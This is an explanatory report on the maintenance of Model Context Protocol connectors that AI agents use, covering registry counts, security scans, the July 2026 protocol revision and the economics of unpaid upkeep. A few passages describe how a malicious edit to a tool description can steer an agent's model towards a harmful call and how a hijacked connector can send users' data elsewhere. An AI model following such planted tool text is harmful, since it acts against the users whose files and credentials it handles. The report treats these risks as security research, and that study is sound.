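# Who pays to maintain the long tail of tools that AI agents depend on

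## The tools AI agents use and the people who maintain them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a meeting, searching a database or paying a bill. The model produces only text, so the agent needs connectors to act on anything outside the conversation. Connectors are small programs that pass the model's requests to a mail account, a database or a web service and return the results. The common standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A connector built to this standard is called an MCP server, and the AI application that connects to it is called the client.

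Anyone can write a connector and publish it for free. Each connector then needs a maintainer, a person who fixes and updates it and releases new versions, because outside services and the standard change and people discover security flaws. The other software that connectors depend on needs maintenance too.

### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

Before MCP, developers wrote separate code to connect each AI application to each service. Connecting ten applications to a hundred services could require a thousand integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 110. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024), presents the standard as a solution to this duplication.

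According to the project's second-anniversary post, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), work had begun that summer, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers. Along with the specification, Anthropic released software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries of code for building servers and clients, and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. It also advertised that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its model at the time, could write new servers quickly. Connectors therefore took little work to build from the start.

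The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added support for servers on the internet in March 2025, formal governance in July and a preview of an official registry, a catalogue of published servers, in September. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation that runs on members' dues. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the AAIF (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The AAIF's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of technical decisions. In the MCP project's notice of the transfer, Anthropic committed to keep investing in development and maintaining core infrastructure.

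Use has grown fast since then. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million SDK downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads have passed 5 billion, and more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so download counts are a better guide to growth than to the number of users. Tool calls measure use more directly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, though this ratio doesn't show how many calls were made.

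### What happens when a user asks an agent to file an invoice

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to an accounting service through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The user gives the assistant a supplier's invoice and types "file this invoice". The exchange follows the steps in *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers actions.

First the client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. One entry might have the name "create_bill", the description "Record a supplier's invoice" and fields for the supplier, the amount and the due date. The client gives the model this list along with the user's request. The model selects the tool and fills in the fields from the invoice.

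At this point the client may ask the user to confirm. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The client then sends the tool's name and the completed fields to the server. The server translates them into a command for the accounting service's API (application programming interface, the set of commands a service accepts from other programs), attaches a credential proving the user is allowed to make the request, and sends it over the network. The service's reply travels back through the server and the client to the model, which reports the result to the user. If the due date was invalid, the server returns a written error message, and the model can correct the date and try again.

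The server in this example receives the invoice details but not the rest of the conversation. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists this separation as a design principle. What else the server can access depends on where it runs.

A local connector runs on the user's machine. In the Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers, the user adds a few lines to a configuration file, and the application then downloads the connector from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and starts it. The connector runs with the permissions of the user's account, so it can do anything to files that the user can. The guide's example connector takes a list of permitted folders as a setting, but only the connector's own code enforces that limit. The configuration file also holds keys for outside services. Unless the user isolates it, a local connector can also open network connections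 like any other program.

A remote connector runs on a computer that somebody else operates, and the user signs in to it over the internet. Under Anthropic's guide for developers, the connector gets only the permissions the user already has on the outside service. It has no direct access to the user's files, but its operator handles every request and can change the code for all users at once.

When a maintainer abandons a remote connector, it stops running once its operator stops paying for it. A local connector costs its author nothing to run, so the abandoned package stays on npm and people can go on installing it, along with any unfixed security flaws.

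### Why an agent's dependence differs from a programmer's

A dependency is software that a program needs in order to run. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) treats MCP servers as dependencies, but notes that they differ from libraries in how they are called. A programmer writes each call to a library into the code, where a reviewer can find it before the program runs. With an MCP server, the model decides during the conversation which tool to call and when.

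The model bases that decision largely on the description, which the connector's author wrote and can edit. A careless edit can change an agent's behaviour even if the code stays the same, and a malicious one can steer the model towards a harmful call. The author also supplies the tool's annotations, which label such things as whether the tool can alter data. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

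Majeed and colleagues studied how often a person checks tool calls by collecting 1,723 client applications from the code-sharing site GitHub. They had a language model classify the code and tested its accuracy on hand-labelled samples. Of the applications, 37.2% halt each tool call until the user approves it, and 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off beforehand. One in five had neither control. These figures are shares of public code projects, many of them small, so they are weak evidence of what proportion of all tool calls run unapproved. Even where an approval step exists, a person may not check every call. The application 5ire, for example, lets a user approve a tool once for all later calls.

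Security staff also have difficulty scanning for MCP servers, because applications that list their servers in a file don't use a standard name for it. Majeed and colleagues found that the most common file name accounted for only 30.7% of these applications. A JavaScript project lists its dependencies in a file with a fixed name, so scanning software can find the list and compare it with databases of known flaws.

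Agents can sometimes do without connectors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* that MCP lost some of its appeal once it became clear that an agent with a command line and internet access could do most of the same things more flexibly. He returned to it because open command-line access is risky and MCP tools are easier to audit and control. An agent that bypasses the connector still depends on the outside service's interface and on any command-line programs it uses to reach it.

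### Six layers and who looks after them

The invoice request relies on six layers of software and documentation, each with its own maintainers: the protocol, the SDKs, the registry, the connector, the packages the connector uses and the accounting service's interface.

Paid staff of large companies do much of the work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the project's governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved seat, but their employers are the companies with most at stake. Den Delimarsky, one of the two lead maintainers, works on MCP at Anthropic, and Clare Liguori, one of the six core maintainers, builds agent tools at Amazon Web Services, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in April. Nick Cooper, another core maintainer, leads OpenAI's technical work on protocols, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. The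 Linux Foundation provides a legal home and infrastructure. Maintainers still leave, and four former lead or core maintainers, including Spahr-Summers, now have emeritus status.

The SDKs have a similar mix of company staff and other contributors. In August 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol project credited Microsoft on its GitHub page with helping to maintain the C# SDK and Google with helping to maintain the Go SDK. The project's *SDK Tiers* sets maintenance standards for official SDKs. The maintainers of a top-tier SDK must resolve critical bugs within seven days and support new protocol features before each new version of the specification comes out. Second-tier maintainers have two weeks for critical bugs and six months for new features, while those in the lowest tier have no deadlines.

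This work will recur on a fixed schedule. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers announced on the project's blog, *Posts*, that they would publish a new specification every March and September, starting in March 2027. They will not delay a release if an SDK is late.

The official registry falls to the project's own maintainers too. Other organisations run further catalogues of connectors.

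Connectors have no common standard of upkeep and no typical maintainer. Soria Parra and Delimarsky celebrate several in an anniversary post. Ben Schoepke built one for the music program Ableton Live so that he could make music by voice while looking after a baby, and a small group of named contributors built another that lets agents direct robots. Other examples come from the makers of the software itself. Blender Lab publishes an official connector for the 3D program Blender, and the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio gained a built-in one in September 2026. Examples in an anniversary post are chosen for charm and variety, so they show the range of maintainers but not how common each kind is.

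The connector depends on packages that its author did not write, such as code for handling dates or making web requests, and those packages depend on others. Companies or volunteers maintain these packages, usually without knowing which connectors use them. The accounting service's staff maintain its interface, and its customers pay for that work. But the company can change or withdraw a command for its own reasons, and connectors that use the command then fail until somebody rewrites them.

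### What an open-source licence promises

The protocol, its SDKs and many connectors are open source, which means their licences let anyone use, copy, change and redistribute the code without payment. MCP uses the Apache License 2.0 by default, and contributors keep the copyright in what they write. The licence disclaims all warranties and, as far as the law allows, the authors' liability for damage. It also does not require them to answer questions, fix faults or release new versions. Anyone may offer support or a warranty for a fee, but only on their own behalf. If an author stops maintaining the code, others may copy it and continue the work, which programmers call forking, but nobody is obliged to.

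An open-source licence therefore leaves upkeep to whoever chooses to do it or fund it. So far, large AI and cloud companies have funded the protocol and the leading SDKs through salaries and foundation dues. Connector maintainers range from software vendors with paying customers to individuals working in their spare time. In the anniversary post, Angie Jones, a vice president at the AAIF, gives the credit to "the individual builders who saw something missing". If she is right about the long tail, the many tools that each have few users, then the layer that handles people's files and credentials most directly has the least assured upkeep. A count is needed to establish how much of the upkeep individuals do. Who else could pay for it, and what happens to users when a maintainer stops and nobody takes over, are separate questions.

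## How many connectors exist, who uses them and what state they are in

Counts of connectors range from about 12,000 to almost 370,000, largely because researchers count different things. The same connector can appear in several catalogues, and some catalogues keep a separate record for every version. Few catalogues have any information about how connectors are used.

### Listings, versions and distinct connectors

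Tang, Chen and Xiao made the largest count of connectors, published in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). They gathered 368,754 valid listings from 17 catalogues and merged those that pointed to the same code, which left 124,267 separate projects. One Chinese catalogue, mcpmarket.cn, supplied more than a third of the listings. The count covers only connectors with public source code, so it leaves out those that companies keep private and run on their own computers.

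The official registry is smaller and easy to overcount, because its programming interface returns one record for each published version. Sinha's *MCP Registry Census* (2026) found 84,241 version records on 28 August 2026 but only 25,423 distinct servers. One server had 1,175 versions. Descriptions appeared to be duplicated in 74.6% of version records but only 3.6% of distinct servers.

In December, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) gave a much higher figure of 78,140 listings, nearly all from the official registry, and described them as deduplicated. If these were all distinct servers, the registry would have had to add about 530 a day since Sinha's census, which is possible because Sinha saw it gain 298 within a single day. The total is also lower than the number of version records in August, so it can't be a plain count of every version. But two Amazon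 listings on the site have the same install count, 1,289,880, which suggests that both point to one package. The 78,140 may therefore include repeated entries, so Sinha's August figure is a safer count of distinct servers.

The security company Censys searches the internet for MCP servers that answer a request. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 such services on 28 April 2026, four days after the search began, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Some of that increase came from broader scanning. This method can find connectors that nobody has listed in a catalogue, but it misses all local connectors, because they run on users' own machines.

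### The official registry in August 2026

The most detailed evidence on the condition of connectors comes from a census of the official registry. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded every public entry in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. The entries for 17,190 servers included a usable address for a GitHub code repository. Kraishan fetched up to 40 files from each repository and used a program to search them for 31 patterns of risky code.

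About two-thirds of the registry, 14,353 servers, had code to scan. Another 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed at the given address. Kraishan excluded servers without code from the security results rather than assuming they were safe.

Most of the scanned servers were obscure. The median server had one star on GitHub, where users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. About half of the servers, 7,156, had no stars.

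The median repository had last changed 16 days before the census, more recently than the star counts might suggest. But the registry was only eleven months old, so few of its entries had had time to fall out of use. The median also excludes servers with dead links, which are the most likely to have lost their maintainers. And a repository may hold other software, so a recent change may not have involved the connector.

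A connector may still work even if the link to its code is dead. The owner may have made the code private, and a package can stay on npm after its repository is gone. Dead entries also build up because publishers cannot delete them, according to the Model Context Protocol project's registry documentation. Sinha found 394 servers whose entries gave neither a web address nor a package, so clients could not reach them. Another 268 remained in the registry although their publishers had marked them as deprecated, meaning that people should no longer use them.

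Kraishan's scanner flagged a serious security problem in 11.1% of the servers it covered. After checking a sample by hand and allowing for false alarms, Kraishan estimated the real figure at about 7.6%. The most common problem was accepting network requests without checking who sent them. Many of these cases came from a few lines of default configuration in software templates. The scanner found no openly malicious instructions in the servers' tool descriptions, but it could have missed disguised ones.

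### Changes that users don't see

Kraishan compared successive versions of the entries for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Just over half had changed their description, packages or web address. In 40.6% of the 8,900, the description or destination changed at least once while the server's name and identifiers stayed the same, which developers call silent drift.

Most of the changes were minor. The largest group was 3,242 servers with rewritten catalogue summaries, and even a corrected spelling mistake would count as a rewrite. The registry does not store the separate tool descriptions that a model reads when it chooses which tool to call, so Kraishan could not measure changes to those, some of which could alter an agent's behaviour.

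Changes of address matter more. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote endpoint, the web address to which clients send requests, to a different host under the same name. A company does this when it changes hosting provider, but so does an attacker who takes over a connector and sends its users' data elsewhere. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine and does not call any of them malicious. The registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a malicious one, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed the connector of the change.

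Servers with silent drift were also more likely to have a serious security finding. Their odds of having one, meaning the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without, were 2.96 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). If 10 in every 100 servers without drift had a serious finding, about 25 in every 100 servers with drift would have one.

Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both drift and security flaws. Project size could also explain the link, since larger projects give a scanner more code to flag and may release more versions. The comparison did not adjust for size. Drift is still a useful warning sign because anyone can detect it from registry records without reading a connector's code.

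### Stars, licences and recent changes

Kraishan then tested whether what users can see before installing a connector predicts serious findings. The table gives the odds ratio for each characteristic with the others held constant. A value below 1 means lower odds of a finding, and an interval that includes 1 means the data show no reliable effect.

| Characteristic of the server | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
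|---|---|---|
| Stars, for roughly each 2.7-fold increase | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Code files, for roughly each 2.7-fold increase | 1.94 | 1.81 to 2.09 |
| Age, for roughly each 2.7-fold increase | 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.48 |
| Repository changed in the past 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89 to 1.68 |
| Repository archived by its owner | 1.52 | 1.05 to 2.21 |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.19 |

Neither recent maintenance nor a licence predicted fewer findings. The estimate for licences is fairly precise, but the one for maintenance has a wide interval, probably because few servers in such a young registry had gone 180 days without a change. The maintenance measure also treats all changes alike, so a maintainer who adds a feature and ignores a security flaw counts as active. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of upkeep, though it shows that a recent date on a repository is a poor guide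 to safety.

Popularity offered only weak protection. When Kraishan ranked servers by stars, the ranking had almost no correlation with the number of findings. The advantage was clearer in the comparison above, between servers of similar size and age, because popular connectors also tend to contain more code. Even without that adjustment, the most starred tenth of servers had lower odds of a serious finding than the least starred tenth (odds ratio 0.68). The most starred tenth had the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5%, and the second-least-starred tenth had the highest, at 18.6%, with no steady trend in between. All six characteristics together explained very little of the variation, so a funder who relied on them to find connectors in need of repair would miss most of the problems.

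### Why earlier studies gave different pictures

Two studies seem to contradict each other. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found connectors more active than ordinary open-source software. But *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) rejected more than half of the entries it examined as invalid or of little value.

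Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 connectors in March 2025 from Anthropic's list and a search of GitHub. To exclude toy projects, they dropped every connector with fewer than ten stars, which left 583. These had a median of 5.5 commits (saved code changes) a week, compared with 2.5 in an earlier study of general open-source projects. The median connector had two contributors, compared with 41 in another such study.

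The comparison favours MCP servers because they are new. MCP was four months old when Hasan and colleagues gathered their data, so most connectors were still in their first burst of development. The median server had about 36 commits and 925 lines of code, while the general projects had 608 commits and more than 21,000 lines. The paper also cites research showing that over 20% of open-source projects become inactive within a year and nearly half by the fourth year, but no MCP server was yet a year old. The small number of contributors may matter more in the long run, since the departure of one person can leave a project with a single maintainer or none.

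Guo and colleagues took their entries from six commercial and community catalogues between July and September 2025. They discarded 8,890 of the 16,950 server entries, or 52.4%. Their filter excluded empty placeholders, unedited templates, copies of other projects with no new work added, and projects with no commits for a year. Pass rates varied widely between catalogues, with 43.4% of server entries passing on MCP.so and 26.4% on MCP Market. A manual check of 500 entries found the filter 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers.

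Many of the rejected projects had never contained a working connector, so rejection does not necessarily mean that a connector was abandoned. Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the servers that passed had been inactive for more than a year. This figure is hard to accept as a rate of abandonment, because their own filter should have removed such projects. MCP was also less than ten months old at the time, so any project idle for a year must have stopped changing before the protocol existed.

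The three studies differ mainly in which connectors they include. Guo and colleagues began with almost everything in the catalogues, including junk entries. Kraishan used a registry to which publishers submit their own entries, and could scan only those with code available. Hasan and colleagues required a minimum of ten stars, which removed 69% of their own collection and would remove most of the official registry, where the median is one star. This rule sensibly excludes student exercises, but it also excludes the long tail. Majeed and colleagues applied the same minimum to the applications that use connectors, so their figures on user approval also leave out the least-known projects.

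None of the three studies followed a fixed group of connectors to see how many lost their maintainers. Upkeep can vary greatly even among tools for the same task. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail, each from a different server. When the researchers collected them, some of the underlying repositories had last changed 15 days earlier, while others had gone as long as 480 days without a change. The most popular repository had 1,015 stars and the least popular had none.

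### Who uses connectors and which ones they install

Use is far more concentrated than supply. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) matched 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download records from npm and PyPI, the main package registry for Python. Servers mainly for software development and other computing work accounted for 90% of downloads. For servers whose tools take actions, about half of PyPI downloads came from the United States and about a fifth from western Europe. Among people who install connectors as packages, early users were mostly programmers.

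Official servers from companies such as PayPal, Stripe, Google and GitHub provided 8,469 of the 177,436 tools in Stein's collection, or about 5%. These servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, or 58%.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems download the same connector repeatedly, while a person who installs one once may call it every day. Remote connectors and those already included in an application such as Claude or ChatGPT need no download. Stein compared the download records with usage figures from Smithery, a catalogue that also covers remote servers, and found that computing tools had a smaller share there, at 80%. This suggests that the download records somewhat overrepresent programmers.

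More recent but less reliable figures suggest even stronger concentration. AgentMarketIndex found install counts for 24,806 listings, which had 99 million installs in 30 days. The top 200 listings had 85% of those installs, and the top ten had 65%. The top two serve Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, and Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. Listings outside the top 200 averaged about 600 installs each. The site had no install counts for the other 53,334 listings.

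The ranking overstates the use of some connectors because it counts every installation of a package. Two of the top ten, color-space and e2e, are general-purpose packages that other software installs for reasons unrelated to MCP. Without them, the other eight would still have 62% of installs. Other packages on the list may have the same problem, and the two Amazon listings probably count the same installs twice. The exact shares are uncertain, but a small group of publishers also receives most of the downloads in Stein's data.

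### Whether hobbyists carry the load

Nobody appears to have measured whether individuals maintain most connectors in their spare time, though it is plausible. Testing this properly would require sorting connectors by whether they come from individuals, start-ups or large vendors, but the available studies use other categories.

According to Sinha's count, the registry had 15,709 publishers in August 2026, and 14,063 of them had published exactly one server. These single-server publishers accounted for 55% of all servers, while the ten largest publishers accounted for 15.5%. A single-server publisher could be a hobbyist, a start-up with one product, or a large company with one official connector. One person can also publish under several names.

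Hasan and colleagues came closer to dividing servers by type of maintainer. In March 2025, Anthropic's list contained 88 official integrations, maintained by the organisations behind the services, and 255 community servers from independent contributors (74% of the list). But Anthropic had selected these entries, and the list was only a small part of what existed. Hasan and colleagues did not separate companies from individuals among the 1,556 servers they found elsewhere on GitHub. Their median of two contributors is consistent with hobbyists and small teams, but a large company may also assign only one or two engineers to a connector.

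Stein's official category covers any legally registered business that the catalogues had marked as such, so it groups a three-person start-up with Google. Companies that the catalogues had not marked count as unofficial, so the 5% figure probably understates companies' share of tools. Their share of use may also be higher than 58%, because the data omit the ready-made connectors in major AI applications.

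The evidence suggests that small publishers supply most of the listings, but that most of what people install comes from companies. The premise is therefore more convincing for the long tail than for the connectors that handle most of the traffic. A few popular connectors may still depend on one unpaid person, which an average for the whole market would not show.

The number of connectors is also becoming a less reliable measure of how many people maintain them. Stein looked for traces of AI coding tools in each project's first month and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true shares are probably higher, since many developers leave no trace of using these tools. One person can now publish several connectors in an afternoon without planning to maintain them. The same tools can also make repairs take less work, but someone still has to notice that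 a connector has broken and publish the fix.

### Unused, finished and abandoned connectors

A connector that rarely changes may be unused, meaning nobody calls its tools; finished, meaning it works and needs no changes for now; or abandoned, meaning it needs a repair that nobody is going to make. A connector can be both unused and abandoned, and then there is little reason to pay for its upkeep.

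The measures in these studies don't reliably show whether a connector is in use, abandoned or finished. An accountant may rely daily on a connector with no stars, because stars record attention on GitHub and many users never visit the site. A connector with no commits for a year may be finished because it reads a file format that hasn't changed. But connectors that rely on an outside service's interface seldom stay finished for long.

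Owners can signal abandonment more clearly by archiving a repository, which closes it to further changes, or by marking a registry entry as deprecated. Sinha found that only about 1% of servers were marked as deprecated. Most maintainers who stop probably do so without telling anyone. To detect these cases, researchers would have to run connectors against the services they link to, record which calls fail and wait to see whether anyone repairs the connectors. Kraishan and Sinha worked from published records and code and did not contact any servers.

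The harm from abandonment also depends on whether users can switch to another tool. Tang and colleagues sorted 1.3 million tools into 58,915 capabilities, such as sending a message through Gmail, and found that 98.5% of tools had at least one alternative. Most tools provide popular capabilities, however, and nearly a quarter of the capabilities had only one tool. In a test of the sorting, only 85% of tools in the same group could do the same job.

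In 60% of the capabilities examined more closely, some projects were actively maintained and others were not. Users of a neglected Gmail connector can therefore often switch to a better one, if they learn that theirs has a problem. If the only connector for a specialised database loses its maintainer, its users have to repair it, pay someone else to do so or go without.

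## What upkeep costs and why users rarely pay for it

Most of the work of keeping a connector running is a response to what other people do, such as releasing a new protocol version or changing the service it connects to. Users seldom notice this work unless it stops.

### A year of upkeep

The table divides a year's work on a small connector into five tasks. The hours are invented and assume a year without emergencies.

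| Task | What sets it off | Hours a year (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Following the protocol | A new MCP specification or SDK version | 16 |
| Following the outside service | The service changes a command or its sign-in rules | 16 |
| Updating dependencies | A package has a fix or drops support for an old version | 10 |
| Answering users | Questions, bug reports and proposed code changes | 10 |
| Handling security reports | Somebody reports a possible flaw | 8 |

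At $100 an hour, these 60 hours would cost $6,000.

Maintainers can postpone some tasks, but when a service withdraws a command, calls that use it fail at once. Developers often respond late even to changes announced in advance. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of applications that rely on hosted language models, in which most of the developers who switched models did so only after the provider had retired the old one.

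Updating a dependency is usually quick, but a flaw several layers down takes longer to fix. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the maintainer of each package in between has to fix it and publish a new release, in order. The connector's maintainer can finish the update only after those releases.

Security reports are hard to budget for. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. He writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that his team takes hours to days to assess one report, though the fix itself is usually quick. A single difficult report could use up the eight hours in the table.

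### The July 2026 protocol change

Until July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and listed the features they supported. A server on the internet could then issue a session ID for the client to attach to every later request. An operator running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the copy that held its session, or store sessions where all the copies could read them. The version dated 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now includes the protocol version and client details, so any copy can answer it, according to the project's release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

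Operators of large services gain most from this change. Jaiswal (2026) points out in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the old design worked well for its original purpose of connecting one application to a program on the same computer. Developers of small local connectors gain little from the change but still have to adapt to it.

The amount of work depends on the connector. If it keeps no information between calls, its author may only need to install a new SDK version, test the connector and publish a release. A connector that keeps a shopping basket between calls must be redesigned to give the model an identifier for the basket, which the model passes back each time. A connector that pauses to ask the user a question must now return the question and end its reply, and the client then repeats the original request with the answer attached. Authors who adopted an experimental feature for long-running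 tasks must move to a new version of it.

The new specification also deprecates three older features, including the one that let a server use the client's language model. These will keep working in every version published within a year. Jones (2026), of the Agentic AI Foundation, acknowledged in May that "implementers have work to do".

Small amounts of work add up across thousands of connectors. As an invented example, suppose each update took four hours at $100 an hour. Updating all 25,423 servers that were in the official registry in August would then cost about $10 million.

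Most server authors have not yet added support for the new protocol. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 remote servers from the official registry and sent each one a request in the old protocol and another in the new one, on 24 October and again on 24 November. In November, 549 servers gave answers that showed which version they supported, and 72.9% of these supported only the old protocol, down from 79.7% of those that answered in October. Of the 422 servers that supported only the old protocol in October and answered both times, 27 had added the new one by November. Sixteen of these 27 were under a single internet domain, so one operator's upgrade may account for most of the change.

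The study could not classify servers that require users to sign in first, and these may be better maintained. Slow change is also normal when the old version still works. Wang and colleagues cite a study done about eight years after Python 3's release, in which 49 of 51 applications still worked with Python 2. Developers of MCP clients were also slow to adopt an earlier change in how clients connect to remote servers. In 2025 Guo and colleagues found that only 27.9% of clients supported the newer method, although the protocol's maintainers had deprecated the old one.

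The specification sets no date for retiring old versions, and a client can support both old and new versions, so the July revision hasn't forced every author to act at once. This moves some of the work to client developers, who have to keep the old code running. If they drop it, users will lose access to connectors that nobody has updated.

*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets a schedule of two releases a year, with the next version due on 30 March 2027. Test versions of the leading SDKs should appear six weeks before each release, and in the last month the maintainers will accept only urgent corrections. The pace is similar to before, when the project published five versions between November 2024 and July 2026, or one about every five months. But connector authors can now plan for each release, and the maintainers expect later versions to require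 less rewriting. The maintainers have also promised at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, though an author who checks a connector only once a year could still miss most of that notice.

### Upkeep as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. An open-source connector is a public good because anyone may copy its code. The operator of a remote connector can lock out people who don't pay, so the model below applies to local connectors and free remote ones.

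Suppose that a connector has *n* users, that each gains a value *v* a year from its upkeep, and that upkeep costs *c*. The work is worthwhile for the users as a group when

*n* × *v* > *c*.

But a single user has reason to pay the full cost only when *v* > *c*. If *c* is between *v* and *n* × *v*, upkeep would make the group better off, but no member would pay for it alone.

In an invented example, 3,000 firms use a connector to file invoices. Upkeep costs $6,000 a year, as in the table, and saves each firm $50 in failed calls and manual work. Together the firms save $150,000, or 25 times the cost. If they split the bill equally, each would pay $2.

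A firm that keeps its $2 still gets the $50 if the others pay, and its $2 alone won't save the connector if they don't. Economists call this free riding. A self-interested firm would pay only if its $2 raised the chance of upkeep by more than 4 percentage points, because 4% of $50 is $2. One contribution in 3,000 is unlikely to do that.

Processing the payment also costs more than the payment itself. If an employee whose time costs $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to get approval, pay and record the expense, the firm spends $15 of staff time to hand over $2. To justify the full $17, the payment would have to raise the chance of upkeep by 34 percentage points. Together, the 3,000 firms would spend $45,000 on paperwork to collect $6,000. That is wasteful, but the total of $51,000 is still well below the $150,000 gain, so free riding, rather than paperwork, prevents the arrangement.

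The simple model leaves out the maintainer's own reasons for doing the work. A maintainer who uses the connector every day may gain more than $6,000 from it and can share the fixes at no extra cost. *Who Is Open Source About?* (Lefkowitz, 2026) lists other benefits: reputation that leads to jobs or clients, influence over how other programmers work, learning from expert feedback, and help from users who become co-developers. These benefits explain why so much free software exists despite the free-rider problem. But a maintainer who changes jobs or interests can lose them while users still need the connector.

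### Why little-known tools fare worst

Some upkeep costs are almost the same for ten users as for ten thousand. Updating a connector after a protocol change takes as long in either case, although users of a popular connector ask more questions. If upkeep has a fixed cost of $6,000 a year and each firm gains $50 a year from it, it is worthwhile only with more than 120 firms. A connector with 30 such users provides $1,500 of value a year, so by this test its maintainer should stop maintaining it. The funding problem concerns connectors that have enough users to justify upkeep but no single user who would pay for it.

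Popular connectors are more likely to have such a user. Suppose one firm in a thousand relies on a connector so heavily that it would lose more than $6,000 without upkeep. A connector used by 3,000 randomly chosen firms has about a 95% chance of having at least one of these heavy users, compared with about 10% for a connector used by 100 firms. A heavy user may assign an engineer to the project to protect its own interests, which also benefits everyone else. This helps explain why company staff maintain the protocol and the leading SDKs.

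Specialised connectors can have few users who each gain a lot. Ten laboratories might each gain $2,000 a year from a connector to an unusual database, and each one's share of the cost would be $600. A group this small could agree to split the bill, since each member can see that its payment matters. But the laboratories may not know about one another. Package registries show authors how many downloads a package has, but not who made them. Finding the other nine could take more effort than any one laboratory is willing to spend.

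### What open source is worth and what maintainers earn

Estimates suggest that the gap between value and cost is far larger for open source as a whole than in the invoice example. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in a 2024 Harvard Business School paper, reported by Zorz, that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. GitHub has put the value of open source at roughly $8.8 trillion, according to worldcube's *Is Open Source Still Worth It in 2026?* *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of development at about 0.1% of the value to users. It also cites a 2024 survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as staff time.

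Estimates of what it would cost to replace free software can exceed what users would pay, because some would manage with less. A small share of widely used packages may also make up most of the total, so these estimates give little idea of the value of a typical connector. However, Koren and colleagues show formally that the market supplies too few open-source packages whenever developers capture less than the full value they create for each user.

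Many maintainers earn nothing from the work. In mid-2024 the software company Tidelift surveyed more than 400 of them, and 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, according to its *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. But only 47% said they received nothing when asked to choose from a list of possible income sources, so some people who call themselves unpaid hobbyists evidently get an occasional donation.

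Unpaid maintainers made up 60% of the survey's respondents, and most of them would like to be paid. *survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, on DevOps.com, reports that 44% of all respondents were unpaid and would appreciate payment, while 16% were unpaid and wanted none. A quarter of all respondents received donations through an organised programme, and 24% did the work as part of a salaried job. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that only 3% had income from open-source foundations and 1% from governments or other public bodies. Among unpaid hobbyists, 78% spent ten hours a week or less on maintenance.

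Tidelift's sample probably understates how common unpaid work is, because 19% of respondents received money from Tidelift itself, and few maintainers overall do. GitHub's figure for unpaid maintainers is lower, at one in three according to worldcube, so estimates depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they define pay. Tidelift's survey also predates MCP and did not cover connector authors as a group.

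Better pay would not keep every maintainer. When Tidelift asked maintainers why they had quit or considered quitting, more cited loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%) than low pay (38%), according to Sonar's *maintainer burnout is real*. The share citing low pay had risen from 32% in the previous survey.

### Whether AI takes away maintainers' rewards

Koren and colleagues argue that AI agents make the shortage worse by cutting maintainers off from their users. Their paper is about vibe coding, in which an agent chooses and assembles open-source packages for a person who may never read the documentation, report a bug or learn the packages' names. Maintainers who rely on visitors for clients, job offers or sales then earn less from the same amount of use.

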